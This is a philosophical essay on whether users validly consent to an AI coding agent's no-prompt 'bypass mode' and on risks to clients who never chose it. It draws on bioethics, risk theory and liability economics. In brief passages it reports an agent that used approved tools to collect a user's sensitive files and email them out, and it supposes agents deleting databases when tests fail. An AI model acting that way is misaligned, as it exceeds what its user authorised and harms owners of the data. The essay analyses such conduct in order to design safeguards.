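Writers on medical ethics usually list five elements of informed consent: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent itself. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, think this list describes hospital rules better than it defines consent. A doctor who needs an operation can give informed consent without disclosure if she already knows everything her surgeon would tell her. On their definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from other people's control. Someone who authorises an action takes on some responsibility for it and gives another person the right to carry it out. A child who merely submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorised it.

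Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research. But the philosopher Tom Dougherty intends the main claims of *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) to apply to other kinds of consent too. The conditions carry over to software fairly easily.

Competence is the ability to perform a particular task, so it varies with the task, comes in degrees and can change from one day to the next. A lawyer who is competent to sign a contract may be unable to work out which of her firm's records an agent could delete. A developer can't assess every user's competence, but it can reserve the switch for account administrators or leave it out of a product for schoolchildren.

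Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, limit disclosure to material risks, meaning those a reasonable person needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. For bypass mode, a developer should explain which files and accounts the agent can reach and whether the user could recover them. It should also share what it knows about how often agents destroy such files and accounts, and mention auto mode as an alternative. A longer list could do harm because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, forms that cover every very serious risk can become too long to understand.

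A user can also satisfy a company's procedure without really authorising anything. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina law under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. In their example of the opposite error, a nineteen-year-old donates a kidney to her twin sister after careful thought, but her state's law doesn't recognise her consent because she is under 21.

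They suggest comparing consent procedures by how often such errors happen. Other things being equal, one procedure is better than another if it produces more real consents, turns away fewer people who really consent, and accepts fewer who don't. Suppose 1,000 users want bypass mode and only 700 understand it. A single click admits all of them, including the 300 who don't. The developer then adds three questions about what the agent can reach, with an explanation and another try after each wrong answer. Suppose the 700 all pass, and of the other 300, 200 learn enough to pass, 60 guess their way through and 40 give up. Real consents rise from 700 to 900 and mistaken acceptances fall from 300 to 60, which is a clear improvement that takes each user a minute. A harder exam that busy experts abandoned would be difficult to compare with the single click, because it would accept fewer people who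 don't understand the mode but turn away more who do.

### How much the user must understand

Many people who sign consent forms don't understand them. *Informed Consent* (Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, 2021) cites a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent requires understanding facts like this, researchers have been experimenting on many people without their valid consent.

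Faden and Beauchamp require a patient to understand the risks and the alternatives, though she need not have learnt about them from her doctor. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a communication by which people waive rights and obligations in controlled and specific ways. On Dougherty's reading, they also require understanding, because the communication fails unless the patient understands what the doctor has to tell her.

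Millum and Bromwich reject the requirement that a person understand the standard disclosure, and they argue from a pair of cases. A researcher asks a volunteer to take a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, she knows only about A and B, and she tells him about both and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the second case, she also knows about C but tells him the same things. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the purpose of disclosure is to stop the person who asks for consent from controlling the decision by withholding information. The researcher must disclose, in terms the volunteer can follow, what she knows, has reason to think is relevant, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear. He needs to understand only that she is asking for consent, how to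 give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. Gopal Sreenivasan also rejects the requirement to understand the standard disclosure, in the Oxford talk *Waiver or Understanding*.

The two cases show convincingly that withholding a known risk can invalidate consent. They are weaker evidence that valid consent requires no understanding of risk, because in both cases the volunteer knows about A and B and knows there may be more.

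Dougherty's example of a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter tests that stronger claim. A medic can move him at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis; wait for engineers, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses and kills him; or prop up the rubble with a beam that will crush his foot. They share no language, so the medic can only gesture that he wants to move the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. The medic has explained as much as he can, but Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. Valid consent therefore requires some grasp of major risks and other options, whoever is to blame for what the person doesn't know.

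Dougherty is more lenient about details. People who tick a box to accept terms of reasonable length without reading them are responsible for not knowing what the terms contain. Someone who tries to understand a side effect and fails can still accept it if she knows roughly how likely and how bad it is.

Suppose a developer labels its bypass switch "dangerous" and adds nothing else.

| View | What valid consent requires | Is the label enough? |
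|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Substantial understanding of risks and alternatives | Only for a user who already knows what the danger is |
| Manson and O'Neill | Successful communication | No, because the user doesn't learn what might happen |
| Millum and Bromwich | Fair disclosure and knowing what one is authorising | No, if the developer knows more that users would expect to hear |
| Dougherty | Fair disclosure and a grasp of major risks and alternatives | Only for a user who knows those already, and if the developer has nothing more it ought to tell her |

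These philosophers would disagree more about a user who gets a short, clear explanation and clicks past it. Millum and Bromwich would consider her consent valid as long as she knows that the agent will act without asking. Faden and Beauchamp would consider it valid only if she already understands the risks. Dougherty would hold her responsible for missing the details, but not if she has no idea that she could lose everything on the machine.

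The disagreement matters less for what a developer should do when the stakes are high. Millum and Bromwich imagine a man who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. They think he might know enough to give valid consent, but that enrolling him would still be wrong, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. That duty becomes stricter as the stakes rise. A developer who agrees with them would still have reason to check that a user understands the risk before letting an agent modify irreplaceable data.

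A developer's duty to disclose also depends on what it knows. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, before anyone knows that it is dangerous, with one who does so in 2000 and keeps quiet about the radiation. Only the second violates a duty to disclose. A developer can't warn users about a fault that nobody has discovered, but once it has records of agents deleting databases, it should tell users about them. It also can't escape blame by keeping no records. Millum and Bromwich think a researcher who is ignorant of well-known risks has failed in a professional duty, even if the volunteer's consent is valid.

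### One click and many actions

A patient usually consents to one operation, but the freelancer's click covers thousands of commands that neither she nor the developer could list in advance. This doesn't invalidate her consent, since Manson and O'Neill argue that no consent can be fully specific or explicit, but it leaves unclear which actions she has agreed to. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill calls consent a propositional attitude, meaning that people consent to an action under some description. A user who agrees to let her agent free up disk space hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete her photographs, even if that is how it frees up the space.

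Consent is simplest when it covers a known action. A user asked to approve deleting a named folder can look inside it first. But she must stop to approve each action, and people pay less attention as the requests increase.

Consent to a class of actions saves a user from having to approve each one, but only if someone defines the class sensibly. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent wants to search her files for prices, and she clicks "Always Allow". Later it uses the same search tool on her whole home directory, finds sensitive files, compresses them and emails them out with another tool she has already approved. She has given permission for each tool, but she never agreed to let the agent collect her sensitive files and send them out.

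Li and colleagues built a program, ConLeash, that defines the class differently. It records where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what the action does to them. A new action goes ahead if it falls within limits the user has already approved. Otherwise, she gets another prompt with a choice of wider limits. On a benchmark of 984 traces of tool use, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it missed 13 of 291 such actions. Users therefore have an option between approving every action individually and approving none.

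Context also limits what a class includes. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" for a diagnosis has agreed to a small sample from the arm. In Millum and Bromwich's example, a nurse who takes two pints can't defend herself by saying the patient agreed.

Turning on bypass mode comes close to consenting to whatever the agent judges useful, which is the broadest consent a user can give. Dougherty considers someone who agrees to let a friend surprise him. If the friend punches him, he can reasonably complain that this was not the sort of surprise he had in mind. A freelancer who turns on bypass mode probably has in mind edits, tests, new software packages and some broken files, not an agent that wipes a database because a test keeps failing.

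She may still have accepted the risk that this will happen. A passenger who knows that drivers sometimes crash accepts some risk of a crash without giving the driver permission to crash. According to Faden and Beauchamp, responsibility passes to the person who authorises an action only if the other party carries it out responsibly and without negligence. Valid consent to bypass mode can therefore cover the mistakes that a carefully built agent still makes, but not those that result from careless engineering.

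Such broad consent is easier to accept if the user can take it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors unlimited discretion, but that waivers a patient can end at any time are relatively easy to accept. An agent in bypass mode should therefore stop as soon as the user tells it to. A user also needs to understand less to withdraw consent than to give it. In Dougherty's shelter, a thumbs-down from the refugee would carry moral weight even though his thumbs-up is not valid consent. So a developer may reasonably question a user before she turns safeguards off, but has no reason to do so when she wants them back on.

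### Updates and new access

Millum and Bromwich point out that a man who agrees to a kiss now has not agreed to one tomorrow. Choosing bypass mode is different, because the freelancer expects it to stay on until she changes it. But she chose it for a particular agent with particular access, and her consent may not apply if either changes.

Suppose the developer updates the model and her chance of losing the database falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 per session. Her consent surely still holds, since the risk she accepted has only fallen. If the chance instead rises to 1 in 2,000, her own expected loss rises from $2 to $10 a session, which is more than the $5 she saves. A reasonable person would want to know that before carrying on. Millum and Bromwich find it clearly implausible that a researcher who learned of another risk before a trial began could keep it from the volunteers. A developer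 that discovers the higher rate has the same reason to tell her.

New access can change the risk even if the model stays the same. If she connects her bank account, the agent can spend her money as well as damage her files, and she may not have considered that when she chose bypass mode. When she connects the account, the developer could ask whether bypass mode should apply to payments too.

The developer should ask for consent again when the risk has become materially worse or the agent can cause a new kind of harm. Asking after every minor update would teach people to click without reading. If the developer restores the prompts until the user answers, it is not overriding her, because she has not yet made a choice about the new risk. This reasoning does not justify resetting her settings after an update that changed nothing important.

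### Consent under pressure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers count a threat as coercion if refusing would leave a person much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. So a manager may well be coercing a programmer if he threatens to sack her unless she runs an agent in bypass mode on her own laptop, where she keeps her family photographs. Dougherty argues that a third party's threat can invalidate consent even when the person receiving the consent can't prevent the threat. For example, a doctor can't rely on a consent form that a patient signs at gunpoint, even if someone else is holding the gun.

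But if only the employer's files are at risk, the employer can consent to the risk because it owns them, even if the programmer is reluctant. A developer can reduce confusion about whose consent is needed by letting companies turn on bypass mode in their own name and blocking its access to employees' personal accounts.

A tight deadline doesn't invalidate the consent of a freelancer who has to finish a job by nine in the morning and can do it only in bypass mode. Some philosophers think consent is involuntary when a person has no decent alternative, even if nobody is threatening them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug would then be unable to consent to taking it, and doctors would have to let her die. The deadline may still make the freelancer read the warning less carefully.

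Prompts can also create pressure. If an agent asks for approval every few seconds, turning the prompts off may be the only way to get any work done, and the developer is responsible for that. One proposal in the same entry is that consent fails to be voluntary enough only if the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options, as when a mugger demands money or a life. By this standard, a user who turns off a badly designed agent's prompts still consents voluntarily enough, because they are free to work without the agent.

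Dougherty's principle is more demanding. If someone has a duty to help another person decide, and she makes her choice because he failed in that duty, he can't use the choice to justify what he does to her. Dougherty's example is a doctor who gives a patient a sedative for anxiety. The sedative also makes her less concerned about risks, so she agrees to an operation he proposes. The doctor can't rely on her agreement, because he impaired her judgement.

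Developers plausibly have a duty to make the cautious setting usable if they reasonably can, and the results for ConLeash suggest that they can eliminate many prompts. A developer that offers only constant interruptions or no safeguards can't rely much on a user's choice of no safeguards. But this applies only if the user chose no safeguards because the cautious setting was unusable. A user who hates all interruptions and would have turned off even one prompt a day can't complain that bad design forced her into bypass mode.

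Consent to a risky option is more convincing when the user also has a good middle option. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of poor patients who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. If the researchers give them the drug whether or not they join, those who still volunteer are choosing more freely. Similarly, a user who has tried auto mode and still prefers bypass mode gives the developer better evidence of what she wants than one who could compare bypass mode only with constant prompts. If bad prompts have invalidated her consent, the developer should improve them rather than force her to keep them, because the bad prompts are the developer's mistake.

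### Other people's claims

Consent changes only what others owe to the person who gives it. In Millum and Bromwich's example, when Yusef lets Shannon kiss him, he waives his own claim against her but doesn't change anyone else's duties. The freelancer can likewise waive any complaint against the developer about the agent deleting her own notes. But she can't waive her client's claim to the database, a colleague's claim to shared code, or the claims of strangers whose addresses are in the database.

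The client can consent for itself under the same conditions. It needs to know that an agent is working on its records unsupervised and roughly what could go wrong. A general clause allowing the freelancer to use "software tools" would give it little of this information. Even a well-informed client can't waive its customers' claims.

People often impose small risks on others without asking, for example by driving, so the lack of consent doesn't prove that bypass mode wrongs those customers. But if they lose something, the developer can't answer their complaint by saying that the freelancer accepted the risk.

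### A test for an opt-out

A developer could ask five questions about a user who has turned off a safeguard:

1. Does she know that the agent will act without asking, what it can reach, and roughly how likely and how bad the worst losses are?
2. Has the developer told her what it knows about accidents and about safer alternatives?
3. Would she have made the same choice if nobody had threatened her and the safeguard had been reasonably convenient?
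4. Are the agent's abilities and access still much as they were when she chose, and can she change her mind at any time?
5. Does everything the agent could damage belong to her, or to people who have validly agreed to the risk?

The freelancer knows that her agent acts without asking and can reach the database, because she gave it access. She doesn't know that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per session. If the developer doesn't know either, Millum and Bromwich would still count her consent as valid, but Dougherty would want her to have at least a rough idea of the danger. If the developer knows the figure and hasn't told her, her consent fails the second question on either view. If she uses Claude Code, she could have chosen auto mode, so constant prompts probably didn't force her into bypass mode. Her consent remains current unless the agent has become more dangerous or she has given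 it new access.

The developer can fix most of these problems by showing her the figure and asking her again. But she would still fail the last question, because the database belongs to her client. She bears only $2 of the $22 that she and her clients can expect to lose per session. Her consent can justify bypass mode for work on her own files but not on the client's database, so the developer could ask her to confirm that the client has agreed before extending bypass mode to the database.

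## Harm to people who did not choose the risk

The freelancer can accept the loss of her own $20,000, but a destroyed database would also cost her clients $200,000, and they didn't choose bypass mode. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by sorting people into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it, and those who decide. One person can have several roles, and the freelancer had all three when only her own files were at stake. With the database at stake, she still decides and benefits, but her clients bear most of the risk. The developer also decides, because it chose to offer the mode, and it benefits if the mode attracts customers.

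### Risks that come to nothing

The database will survive in most years, so it isn't obvious that she wrongs her clients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares throwing a brick from a high building at someone with throwing one without checking whether anybody is below. Most people would blame the careless thrower even if the street is empty, although he doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

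Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who lets a heavy load cross an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, a theory that judges acts only by their actual results has to count her decision as right. It also gives her no guidance when she has to decide.

Oberdiek (2012) argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that imposing a risk needs justification because it can reduce a person's autonomy. In his view, people need enough safe options from which to plan their lives, and a hidden trap on a path takes away one safe route, even from a walker who never steps in it. He can't appeal to the distress of people who learn that they were in danger, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell explains, because he is interested in risk itself. He accepts that some risks are too remote to matter in this way, such as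 the risk that a trap in a distant forest poses to someone who lives and works in a city.

Each of the freelancer's sessions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, which may be as remote as the forest trap. But over a year of sessions, the chance of losing the database is about 18%, which is not remote. Her clients take orders and make promises on the assumption that their records will be there, and the yearly risk makes it much less safe for them to run their businesses that way.

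*Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* disputes Oberdiek's account. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and the paper denies that risk in this sense is harmful. One reason to agree is that evidence can mislead. If all the signs point to a trap but there isn't one, the path was safe all along. But her clients can have a complaint even if the risk did not harm them, just as people can blame the brick thrower without deciding whether he harmed anyone. And the developer has to decide whether to allow bypass mode before anyone knows how a session will end.

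### Which risks people may impose

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance at all counts, ordinary life becomes impossible. Driving through a town slightly raises the risk of killing a resident, so any resident could forbid all traffic. Hansson thinks requiring actual consent fails in the same way, because neighbours could veto each other's cars and coal fires, and everybody would block everybody else.

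An obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nozick found this hard to reconcile with a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a theory sets no minimum size for harms that are sure to happen, it is unclear how it could justify a minimum probability for harms that are only possible.

Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, permit it if the person compensates anyone she harms, or permit it if she compensates everyone she puts at risk. If the freelancer had to compensate only for actual harm, she would owe her clients $200,000 after a disaster. If she had to compensate for the risk itself, she would owe them about $20 per session, assuming they are risk neutral. Either way, she would expect to pay more than the $5 she saves.

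Compensation has limits even when the person who caused the harm can pay. Nozick thought people would live in fear if anyone could break their arms and then compensate them fairly. He also objected that someone who acts first and compensates later keeps the whole gain from the exchange. If the freelancer had asked her clients beforehand, they could have demanded a discount, but a payment that only covers their loss gives them no share of what she saved.

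Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky act may owe something too. An epileptic who is banned from driving might never have hurt anyone, and without a car he may struggle to get to work. The people the ban makes safer should compensate him for this disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. Nozick used this principle to defend a minimal state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that his defence fails at every step, but the point about the epileptic is still plausible on its own. It suggests that a developer that withdraws bypass mode to protect clients should give users a decent substitute, such as a good auto mode.

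Hansson starts from a presumption that people may not expose one another to risk, and asks what can override it. Risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total expected harm. Hansson tests this rule with the example of a gas leak in a factory. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, for a total of ten expected deaths. The rule favours sending in the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to expose one person to that much risk.

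The opposite rule, that every risk must benefit the person who faces it, would again stop all traffic, since nobody gains from a stranger's driving. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Two drivers endanger each other, but both are better off than if neither could drive. Someone can put up with fumes from a factory near his home because he uses goods from a factory near someone else's. But a society could meet this condition and still leave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that gains very little. Hansson finally proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only when society shares out its risks fairly and that person gains from the arrangement.

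Hansson's rule and ordinary risk analysis both count against bypass mode at the original figures. If skipping prompts is instead worth $30 a session to the freelancer, she and her clients together gain $8, so bypass mode would pass ordinary risk analysis. Under Hansson's rule, she would still have no right to impose the risk on her clients if they get nothing in return, either from this practice or from a wider exchange of risks.

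His rule still allows some unsupervised agents. Suppose a better agent destroyed the database only once in 200,000 sessions, reducing the clients' expected loss to $1 a session. If competition led freelancers to pass on $2 of their savings through lower fees, the clients would be $1 better off and the freelancer $2.90 better off. The rule would be harder to satisfy for strangers whose addresses are in the database, because they would get no discount.

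### What the freelancer has to lose

The clients' expected loss of $20 a session is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who makes the choice. It arises even if the freelancer makes no mistake, because she can know the exact odds, wish her clients well and still profit from bypass mode. Better warnings about her own losses would therefore not reduce it.

Making her pay for her clients' losses would deter her, but only if she has enough to lose.

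| What she faces after a disaster | Her expected cost per session | Her net gain from bypass mode | Does bypass mode pay for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own loss of $20,000 | $2 | $3 | Yes |
| The full loss of $220,000 | $22 | −$17 | No |
| The full loss, but she has only $30,000 to lose | $3 | $2 | Yes |
| The full loss, but she has only $100,000 to lose | $10 | −$5 | No |

Full liability works because it makes her count the full $17 that she and her clients lose together. If she has only $30,000 to lose, she again ignores most of the harm. If her own $20,000 loss comes out of that first, her clients can recover only $10,000 of their $200,000 loss.

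The threshold is $50,000, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $5, the amount she saves. Liability can therefore deter her even if she can't afford to compensate her clients fully. But many freelancers may have less than $50,000 to lose, and some can limit their losses by trading through a limited company.

Her conduct is also negligent under the Learned Hand test, which another Jotwell review discusses. Under that test, someone is negligent if she omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevents. The prompts cost $5 a session and prevent $22 of expected loss. According to the review, Oberdiek thinks scholars who rely on this kind of balancing answer the moral question too simply. Hansson's repairman is a reason to agree with him, but the conclusion about the freelancer is the same either way.

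### Limits beforehand or damages afterwards

In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examines when society should control dangerous activities through liability, which makes people pay after an accident, and when through safety regulation, which requires precautions in advance. He compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. His regulator is a public agency, but a developer that forces a safeguard on its users is in a similar position.

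One reason to prefer liability to regulation is that the person who takes a risk usually knows better than a regulator what she gains and what precautions would cost. If she has to pay for accidents, she can use that knowledge to decide how careful to be. But the developer may know better than the freelancer how often agents destroy databases. A developer that has data on this has a stronger case for setting limits than one that is guessing.

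If a user couldn't pay for the harm they might do, that is a reason to set limits in advance. Economists call people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do "judgment-proof", and the freelancer with $30,000 is one of them.

Another reason for limits is that victims may be unable to win a lawsuit. Suppose the freelancer is rich, but her clients have only a probability q of proving what happened and making her pay. Her expected cost per session is $2 + $20q. When q is below 15%, this is less than the $5 she saves. A client who finds an empty database will probably trace the loss to her agent. People whose addresses leak from the database will find it much harder to trace the leak, because the criminals who defraud them could have bought the addresses elsewhere.

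Hansson gives a medical example of this problem. A chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About five of the fifteen patients are ill because of the chemical, but nobody can tell which five, so no patient can show that it harmed him, even though an outside observer can see that it does harm. A developer with records from many users may likewise be able to detect a pattern of leaks that no victim could prove in court. Preventing such leaks matters more because victims will rarely receive compensation.

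Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, since courts get involved only after accidents, while regulators must check people who would never have had one. Software changes this comparison because a developer can enforce a limit on every user's machine with almost no staff. The main burden falls on users, who would spend time on compulsory prompts even when nothing was going to go wrong.

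Shavell showed in another 1984 paper that combining regulation with liability is often best, with the regulatory standard set lower than it would be without liability. The standard guarantees a minimum of care from people who can't pay damages or won't be caught, and the threat of damages makes others take more care. For agents, this would mean compulsory checks on a few actions, such as deleting a production database, and liability for everything else. A ban on bypass mode would restrict a programmer working on a harmless copy as much as one working on the only original.

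Insurance might have some of the same effect. An insurer that covered the clients' full loss would need to charge the freelancer about $40,000 a year for bypass mode, before its own costs, and she would turn the prompts back on to avoid that charge. This works only if the insurer can see which mode she uses. With a flat premium, she would pay the same for careful and careless work, and insurance would remove the remaining deterrence. A developer could help by letting users share a reliable record of their settings with an insurer.

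### Ethics settings in self-driving cars

Philosophers have debated a similar question about self-driving cars, which may face a crash in which they can protect either their passengers or a larger number of people outside. A personal ethics setting lets passengers choose in advance what the car should do, while a mandatory ethics setting makes every car follow the same rule. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) defend a mandatory rule that minimises harm to everyone affected, even though some passengers would die because of it.

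Some argue that letting drivers choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. In an invented example with two drivers, Ana and Ben, a selfish setting lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by 3 per million and raises the other driver's by 8. If both choose it, each driver's risk rises by 5 per million.

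| | Ben chooses the impartial setting | Ben chooses the selfish setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses the impartial setting** | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 18, Ben 7 |
| **Ana chooses the selfish setting** | Ana 7, Ben 18 | Ana 15, Ben 15 |

Ana and Ben are each safer with the selfish setting, whatever the other chooses. But if both choose it, each faces a risk of 15 when it could have been 10. Gogoll and Müller expect that even people who would prefer to be impartial will switch to the selfish setting once they see others taking advantage of them. A rule imposed by the state makes both drivers safer than their own choices would, so it need not be paternalistic.

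There is some evidence of this temptation. Bonnefon and colleagues, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), found that people tend to agree that everyone would be better off with cars that minimise casualties, but have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. However, in a representative German survey by Krügel, participants were willing to take some risk themselves for others' benefit when they chose driving manoeuvres that shifted risks among road users, rather than who would die in a crash. Decisions about agents resemble the choice of manoeuvre, since a freelancer who switches off prompts shifts a small risk rather than choosing a victim.

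Some users of agents are in Ana and Ben's position. Suppose two programmers share a database that holds $40,000 worth of work for each of them. When one of them runs a session in bypass mode, she saves $5, but each of them has an expected loss of $4. On average, she gains $1 and her partner loses $4. If each runs one such session, both lose $3 on average. Both could sincerely vote for a rule that keeps prompts on, yet switch them off without one. A developer that lets a team lock its own settings would solve their problem without overriding anyone who had not agreed.

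The original freelancer's relationship with her clients is different. They don't run agents on her data, so a ban on bypass mode costs her $3 a session and gives her no protection. The case for a limit depends on what she owes them, not on her own long-term interest. Competition can still push freelancers toward bypass mode, in a slide like the one that worries Gogoll and Müller. Clients rarely see which mode a freelancer uses, so if the users of bypass mode cut their fees by $2 a session, a careful freelancer looks expensive and may have to switch to keep her clients.

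In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He thinks most people would choose selfish personal settings, which would treat pedestrians merely as means to the passengers' survival and cause more deaths. He admits that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but objects that it also uses some people merely as means and lets the state take a life-or-death moral decision away from the individual. He compares it to a "survival lottery" in which doctors kill randomly selected healthy people for their organs. People would live in fear of such a lottery even if it saved lives overall. Bracanović therefore wants cars that have no rule for choosing one life over another, and accepts that more people will die than under a mandatory rule.

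His argument has little force against permission prompts. A prompt before a deletion makes an accident less likely, which benefits everyone with data in the system, and it doesn't sacrifice one client to protect others. His argument would apply to an agent instructed to wipe one client's records whenever that would save three other clients' records, and a developer would have good reason not to give an agent that instruction.

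A car also probably cannot avoid settings altogether. Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users even in normal traffic, for example by how much distance they keep from a cyclist, and that a simple rule such as braking does not avoid the ethical question. An agent's developer faces the same difficulty, because an agent that never weighs the interests of outsiders exposes them to whatever risk its user chooses.

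Gogoll and Müller want the government to bind all manufacturers, and a single company would struggle to achieve the same result. Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two firms sell cars that prevent 80% of road deaths, leaving 20 of every 100. With one firm's cars, 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians die, while with the other's, 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians die. Buyers would flock to the second firm. A developer that protects its users' clients with compulsory prompts could likewise lose those users to a rival, and the clients would then be no safer. The argument for a common rule is therefore stronger than the argument for one company's override, although a company can still refuse to contribute to the harm itself.

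### A model of control over agents

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who should control an agent that works inside a user's online account. Its model has three parties: the user, the company that provides the agent (the "developer" in this report), and the platform where the user has her account, such as an online shop or social network. The platform is a separate business and may want to keep agents out.

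Each party first invests money or effort. The user sets up and monitors her tasks, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform maintains its security. They then bargain over the value that the agent creates. Zhang and Xu divide this value by a standard formula, the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds to the others. The provider receives

(1/6) × [2(V − K) + v(user and provider) + v(provider and platform) − 2v(user and platform)]

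Here V is the value created when all three cooperate, K is the expected harm, and each v is what two parties could achieve without the third. The harm falls as the provider's investment i rises, according to K = ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i), where ρ₀ is the initial risk and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces risk.

Under the formula, the provider spends too little on safety when users have control because K has a weight of only two sixths. The provider therefore gains a third of the value of any harm it prevents. If a safety feature costs $1 and prevents $2 worth of harm, society gains a net $1. The provider would get back only about 67 cents, so it leaves the feature out unless liability or some other rule changes its incentives.

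Platform control has a different drawback, which economists call hold-up. Suppose a user has spent weeks setting up an agent to do her shopping, and its provider has spent a year adapting it to one shop. The shop, as the platform, can now threaten to block the agent unless it gets a larger share of the gains. The user and the provider can achieve nothing without the shop, so their joint term in the formula is zero. Because they expect this, they invest less from the start. Under user control, they can carry on without the shop's cooperation, so the term is positive and both have a reason to invest more.

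Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise, with an auditor or regulator setting a maximum expected harm. If an agent meets this standard, the user has the right to use it and the platform can't refuse it merely for being automated. The platform can shut out an agent that fails. In their main numerical example, welfare falls 19.5% short of the ideal under platform control, 17.5% short under user control and 9.5% short under certification. Certification beats both alternatives only when the maximum expected harm is between 0.022 and 0.047 on the model's scale, where an agent with no investment has a risk of 0.15. At the best standard, the provider would not seek certification without some further reward, such as a subsidy or reduced liability.

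These figures are illustrative, since Zhang and Xu chose the numbers rather than estimating them from any market. Several of their assumptions also matter a good deal in applying the model to overrides.

The provider can make only one kind of investment, which makes the agent both more useful and safer, so a safety standard also forces it to make the agent more useful. In the shopping agent example, which sets total value at $50 billion a year, certification recovers $3.73 billion through greater productivity and only $0.05 billion through reduced harm. If safety features slowed the agent down, as permission prompts do, certification might look much less attractive.

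The model also understates the harm to outsiders. Zhang and Xu subtract K from the value that the three parties divide, as if those three bore all of it. But the freelancer's clients take no part in the bargaining. If they bear the harm, and neither the law nor bad publicity makes the provider answer for it, the provider gains nothing from preventing it, rather than the third it would gain in the model.

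In the basic model, expected harm is slightly lower under user control than under platform control. The provider gets the same third of any prevented harm under both, but it invests slightly more under user control (1.08 against 1.01). Zhang and Xu also map a set of cases with a higher initial risk, and platform control is better in 46% of them. That result depends on an added assumption that only 15% of the provider's investment goes into security when users have control. Their finding about hold-up is more robust, since it appeared in all 14 variants of the model they tested. Certification beat both alternatives in 13 of those variants.

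Making freedom conditional on safety is a useful idea even if the numbers attached to it are not. Suppose the developer allows bypass mode on a production database only after the agent has restored a recent backup. If the backup cuts the clients' loss from $200,000 to $10,000, their expected loss falls from $20 a session to $1. Adding the freelancer's own $2 brings the total expected loss to $3, less than the $5 she saves. She keeps her chosen mode and has a reason to make backups that she wouldn't have under a permanent ban.

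### If the clients agreed

A developer might be protecting people who don't want protection. If well-informed clients have accepted an unsupervised agent in return for faster or cheaper work, the freelancer is no longer imposing the $20 cost on them without asking.

Informed clients would probably seldom agree to the original terms, because the freelancer gains $3 a session from bypass mode and they expect to lose $20. They could pay her $10 a session to keep the prompts on, and both sides would be better off. If they know this and still accept bypass mode, the figures probably leave something out, such as a good backup that makes their real loss much smaller. Their agreement is then evidence that the developer has overestimated the harm.

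Such bargains are possible only if the clients know which mode she uses and can check that she keeps her word. They also leave out the people whose details are in the database, who can't each negotiate with a programmer they have never heard of.

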